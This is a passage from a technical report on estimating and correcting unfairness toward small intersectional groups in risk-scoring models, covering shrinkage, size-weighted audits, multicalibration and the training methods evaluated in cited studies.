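Other results show how the allowance for sampling error changes with the number of cases, but their exact values are less useful. In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), the allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, as in the simple formula. But its largest term is about 187/√n for a group with a weight of 1 in the fairness constraint, so that term falls below 100 percentage points only when n passes 35,000. According to the paper, no attempt was made to find the tightest constant.

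*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) assumes that the tuning sample is independent of the score, which rules out Narla's first approach of setting thresholds on the training records. For simplicity, it also assumes that the score is calibrated within each group. A hospital using a vendor's model can usually meet the first condition by using its own patients' data, but it would have to check the second, which also requires data from every group.

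Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, work out which groups need the most data for a linear model to treat similar people similarly, which is a different aim from equal error rates. Their formula leaves out a constant, so it can rank groups but can't give the number of records each needs. In the Adult data, Black men ranked highest in data needed among four groups by race and sex, but had only 2,616 records, compared with 19,174 for white men. A German credit dataset they also examined had no single women. They suggest collecting more data where possible, and involving people in the decisions where it is not.

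## Methods that share data across small groups

A threshold based on only the 20 positives in a small cell is unreliable. But the hospital usually has hundreds of positives in related cells, such as patients of the same race but the other sex, whose scores are also informative. Some methods use these records to make each cell's threshold more reliable. Others replace the thresholds with a corrected score or a retrained model.

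### Pulling small cells towards larger groups

Shrinkage replaces a cell's measured rate with a compromise between that rate and the rate in a larger group:

estimate = w × (cell's rate) + (1 − w) × (larger group's rate)

w = V / (V + squared standard error)

V is the variance of the true rates across cells. The hospital can estimate it by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured rates, as Lum and her co-authors do in audits. A cell with many cases has a small standard error, so w is close to 1 and the cell's estimate stays close to its measured rate.

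Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, so V is 25. A cut-off of 60 flags 80% of positives in the hospital as a whole, but only 12 of the 20 positives in one cell. The squared standard error for 20 positives is about 80, so w is 25/105, or 0.24, and the estimate for the cell is 75%. The hospital can do the same at a cut-off of 50 and then look for the cut-off that gives 80%:

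| | Rate at 60 | Rate at 50 | Cut-off for a rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's own records | 60% | 80% | 50 |
| After shrinkage, with 20 positives | 75% | 88% | 56 |
| After shrinkage, with 246 positives | 64% | 82% | 51 |
| Whole hospital | 80% | 90% | 60 |

If the cell's low rate was due to chance and its patients resemble everyone else, a cut-off of 50 would flag 90% of its positives, while a cut-off of 56 would flag 84%, which is closer to the target. But if the cell's true rate at 60 is 60%, a cut-off of 56 would flag 68%. Shrinkage reduces the average error across all cells but increases it for unusual ones, which may be most in need of a different threshold.

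A hospital can also use a regression to predict each cell's rate from its race, sex and age, and pull the cell's measured rate towards that prediction instead of the hospital-wide rate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that its regression method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, and gave reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 records. Auditors otherwise tend to leave such groups out, or merge them into an "other" category whose members may have little in common.

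A regression that only adds the effects of race and sex assumes that the model treats Black women as one would expect from its treatment of Black people and of women overall. When a subgroup is very small, the regression's prediction counts for more than the subgroup's own data, so the estimate could hide the kind of discrimination that Crenshaw described.

Pulling every cell's rate towards a fixed number is even riskier. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, examine the common shortcut of adding the same small constant to every count so that no cell is empty. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives a cell with no records a rate of 50%, whatever the true rate among its members. With 2,000 census records and eight attributes, which make at least 256 cells, the estimated gap between the best and worst cells depended almost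 entirely on the constant rather than the true gap.

Shrinkage makes thresholds more reliable, but the hospital still has to know each new patient's cell to apply them.

### Weighting gaps by group size

The size-weighted audits of Kearns and his co-authors can cover many overlapping groups at once. For the share of people flagged, the requirement is

P(in group) × |share flagged overall − share flagged in group| ≤ γ

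where γ is the permitted limit. The version for false positive rates counts only people without the outcome.

Weighting each group by its share of the population makes small groups much easier to audit. If a model flags 20% of 10,000 people, the flagged share in a group of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Multiplying by the group's 1% share reduces that to 0.04 points. For a group of 5,000, the weighted standard error is 0.28 points, so the small groups no longer have the noisiest estimates.

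Kearns and his co-authors also use this measure in training. One algorithm fits a model, another searches for the group with the largest weighted gap, and the first then adjusts the model to reduce that gap. The search may miss the worst group. On five sets of Californian census records, Němeček and colleagues consistently found groups with notably larger weighted gaps than those found by GerryFair, the software for this method. An organisation that relied on GerryFair could therefore certify a model that breaks the limit. When Němeček and colleagues trained models with their own slower search, they never had to constrain more than 47 groups, although one dataset had 56 million possible groups. On new data, the largest weighted gap was slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

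As Himmelreich and colleagues point out, weighting each group's gap by its share of the population lowers the standard for small groups. With a limit of 1 point, a group that makes up 20% of the population can have a gap of up to 5 points, while a group that makes up 2% can have a gap of up to 50. These two gaps affect the same number of people, which is a good reason to use the measure to estimate total harm, but each member of the smaller group bears ten times the extra risk.

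Himmelreich and his co-authors also argue that the measure rewards an organisation for collecting less data. Suppose a model is right for 15% of people in one group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the dataset, the weighted gap is 0.7 points. If the organisation collects more records from the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 14 points, although the model is no worse. Taking the weights from census figures instead of the organisation's dataset would remove this incentive, but the measure would still set a lower standard for small groups.

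Their alternative requires every group to reach a minimum rate instead of requiring equal rates. The optimist's and pessimist's rules both compare each group's rate with the same minimum, so a group's share of the population makes no difference, and a hospital cannot pass by making the best-treated group worse off. But with a minimum of 75%, groups with rates of 76% and 95% would both pass, so a large gap could remain.

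Because the optimist's rule is easy to pass with few records, Himmelreich and his co-authors tested whether their rules discourage data collection. They trained models on growing samples from 18 standard datasets. The highest minimum that the models could pass tended to rise with more data, even under the optimist's rule, but the extra data also improved the models. A hospital that has bought a finished model can't retrain it, so more records would only narrow the margin of error. Under the optimist's rule, the hospital could still have a better chance of passing if it didn't collect them.

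These audits need group membership only in past records. They can reveal a gap, but the hospital needs another method to close it.

### Correcting the score group by group

A multicalibrated score is calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), with an algorithm that can correct a finished model's scores. In practice, it works roughly as follows:

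1. Divide the scores into intervals, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each group and interval, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome. Skip any combination with too few people.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift the scores of everyone in that combination by the difference.
4. Repeat until every difference is within the tolerance. A shift can upset the calibration of an overlapping group, so one pass is rarely enough.
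5. Save the shifts and apply them in the same order to each new person, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

Suppose 100 people in each of four cells all have a score of 20%, and the list contains women, men, Black patients and white patients:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
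| Original score | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Raise women by 10 points | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Raise Black patients who score 30% by 10 points | 20% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Lower women who score 30% by 10 points | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The corrections produce the right score for Black women even though the list doesn't include them as a group, but this won't always happen. If the outcome affected 30% of white men and Black women but 10% of white women and Black men, a score of 20% for everyone would look correct for both sexes and both races. The hospital would have to add the combinations to its list to find the error.

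A single cut-off on the corrected score can replace several cut-offs on the original one. For example, a cut-off of 30% flags the Black women in the table but not the other patients, although all started with the same score. To apply the shifts, the hospital must know each new patient's race and sex, and the legal objections to separate thresholds apply here too. It could avoid this by using other features, such as the clinic, to define the groups, but the corrected score might then be miscalibrated by race.

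Each shift lowers the average squared error on the tuning sample by the share of people it affects multiplied by the square of the shift's size, so the process has to end. The correction therefore doesn't require a loss of accuracy. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), the drawback is a more complex model.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) derives how many more records are needed as the permitted error, ε, shrinks. If the number of groups can increase as ε shrinks, the number of records grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for calibration in the population as a whole. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many records instead of four. The number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 24 groups to 2,592 takes about 2.5 times as many records, whereas separate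 thresholds would take more than 100 times as many.

Much of this saving comes from weighting each group's error by its size. If ε is 1%, the scores for a group that makes up 2% of the population could be wrong by 50 percentage points on average. The objection to Kearns et al.'s audits also applies here.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring the multicalibration error of an existing score can take more computation than producing a multicalibrated one, so a vendor's score may be harder to check than to correct.

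Ordinary training sometimes makes the correction unnecessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran 40,000 experiments with eight datasets and ten kinds of model, using groups such as college graduates over 40. Correcting the scores requires records that the model has not trained on, so for a fair comparison they let the uncorrected models train on those records too. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within each group, and the correction added little. It helped more with poorly calibrated models and with large image and language models.

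The quality of the training labels also affects calibration. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tested models trained on incomplete or indirect labels, using tabular data, photographs and online comments. These models were less well calibrated than others, and correction was especially useful for them because they started with larger errors.

Perfect calibration in every group does not equalise error rates, even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose two groups of 500 people both have a base rate of 20%. In the first, 100 people have a risk of 80% and 400 have a risk of 5%. In the second, 200 have a risk of 35% and 300 have a risk of 10%. If everyone's score equals their risk, a cut-off of 25% gives the groups true positive rates of 80% and 70%, and false positive rates of 5% and 32.5%. A hospital that wanted equal opportunity would still need separate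 cut-offs.

### Estimating combined gaps from single attributes

An organisation may have enough Black people and enough women in its file to measure the share of each group that is flagged, but too few Black women to do the same for them. Molina and Loiseau study what can be inferred about the gaps between combinations of attributes from the gaps for single attributes. They measure a gap as the ratio of the highest flagged share to the lowest.

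The gaps multiply if the attributes are independent of each other both in the population and among flagged people. In that case, if the model flags one race 1.3 times as often as the other, and one sex 1.2 times as often as the other, the largest ratio between combinations is 1.3 × 1.2, or 1.56. The organisation could calculate this without a reliable estimate for any single combination.

The calculation fails for the rule that accepts only Black men and white women. Race and sex are independent in that population, and the ratio for each attribute is 1, so the predicted ratio between combinations is also 1. But among the people the rule accepts, everyone Black is a man and everyone white is a woman, so the second condition fails completely. Black women and white men have no chance of acceptance.

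For attributes that are not independent, Molina and Loiseau prove a looser bound. It multiplies the product of the ratios by

e^(2√2 × s / √δ)

where s measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions, and δ is the share of comparisons between randomly drawn groups that the bound is allowed to miss. If s is only 0.1 and δ is 10%, this factor is about 2.4, which raises the bound in the example from 1.56 to 3.8. The comparisons it misses may be the ones that involve the smallest groups, since a random draw rarely selects them.

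Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, using a model that predicted poverty and 12 sets of eight attributes. The simple product was reasonably close to the true ratio, and with small samples it was more reliable than adding a constant to every count. The guaranteed bound was far too high, and they acknowledge that their bounds are "not very effective". The estimates improved when they merged closely related attributes into one where there were enough records.

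A large product is therefore a good reason to collect more data on the combinations, but a small product does not show that the combinations are treated equally. The calculation also cannot be used to set a decision threshold for anyone.

### Training on larger groups or clearer gaps

An organisation that can retrain its model can choose which gaps between groups the training should reduce. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) constrains only groups large enough for the result to carry over to new data. These include groups defined by a single attribute, groups defined by a pair of attributes, and any full combination of attributes above a minimum size. During training, a second model learns to predict from the main model's scores which of these groups a person belongs to, and the main model learns to make that prediction difficult. A single second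 model covers all the groups, which keeps the computation manageable.

Their hardest test used 1,994 records of US communities with 18 yes-or-no attributes, which allow 262,144 combinations. Only 1,180 combinations appeared in the file, and all but five of those each made up at most 1% of the records. The method balanced accuracy and demographic parity better than one that constrained only single attributes. It also equalised the single attributes better than GerryFair did. With larger groups, the methods performed about equally well.

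The method can also use incomplete records. If a person's religion is missing, that person still counts in training as a member of the groups defined by race and sex, whereas GerryFair has to discard the record. In a test on the Adult data with some attributes deleted, the method gave better results than GerryFair. But the finished model takes the protected attributes as inputs, so the organisation must know them for each new person. Kim and his co-authors also found that the smallest groups were not guaranteed fair treatment, even when the training included them.

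SAFER, the training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, includes small groups but gives little weight to gaps that chance could explain. It penalises the part of each gap that exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. It treats that margin as fixed at each training step, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the estimates noisier instead of narrowing the gap. It also applies a much weaker penalty to all gaps so that training does not stall just above the margin.

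The researchers compared SAFER with six other methods on five datasets. For each method, they looked for the most accurate version that at least halved the average significant excess in true positive rates. SAFER's version was the most accurate on every dataset. Its advantage was clear on the Adult dataset, which has 228 groups, but tiny on a German credit dataset. Three of the other methods together reached the target in only 3 of 15 attempts. The target suits SAFER, however, because it counts only the statistically significant part of each gap, which SAFER is designed to reduce.

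The German data show why it can help to ignore gaps that could be due to chance. With 500 training records and 32 groups, almost none of the gaps was statistically significant. Without the margin for chance, a strong penalty made the model's predictions about as uninformative as giving everyone a risk of 50%. With the margin, the predictions stayed almost as accurate as the unconstrained model's.

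The same margin can leave real unfairness in place. The groups in the Adult test averaged about five positives each in the training data. With five positives and a true positive rate of 80%, 1.96 standard errors is 35 percentage points, so a real gap of 30 points would receive only the weak penalty. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and they leave uncertain or partly missing group membership for future work.

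### Single attributes and combinations in emergency care

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested how much correcting for combinations of attributes adds to correcting for each attribute separately. They trained models to predict which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital, using 160,016 visits to an adult department and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, both in Boston.

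One set of models used multicalibration. Another used a training method that reduces the highest false negative rate in any group while keeping overall accuracy high. This avoids levelling down, because raising the error rate of a better-treated group would not help the model meet its goal. The table gives averages across the combinations of race, ethnicity and gender, over 100 random splits of the data:

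| Measure | No correction | Each attribute separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibration error, children | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Admissions the model missed, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Correcting each attribute separately produced half of the improvement in calibration for adults and about four-fifths for children. For adults, it also produced more than half of the improvement in missed admissions. The models' ability to rank patients hardly changed, but at the children's hospital, the method that targeted missed admissions made the models somewhat less precise at very high cut-offs.

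Some combinations gained more than the average. Correcting combinations instead of each attribute separately reduced the calibration error for Asian men from 9.1 to 6.2 points. The share of their admissions that the model missed fell only from 20.5% to 19.2%, still far above the average. For American Indian or Alaska Native men, who accounted for about 0.1% of visits, the share of admissions missed fell from 21.8% to 20.6%, but the 95% interval for the new figure is 14% to 27%. The study left out combinations that made up less than 0.1% of patients, so it can't show whether the benefit extends to even smaller groups.

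Missing data on group membership is a problem for these methods too. At the children's hospital, 38% of visits listed the patient's race as "other," a category that included visits where race was unknown or the family declined to answer. A correction for that category may not suit any particular group within it.

The outcome may also reflect unequal treatment. At the adult hospital, 39% of white patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients' visits. Lett and colleagues treat such differences as a reason not to aim for demographic parity. But if doctors had been too slow to admit Black patients, even a model that was perfectly calibrated for Black women and Black men would reproduce that mistake in its predictions.
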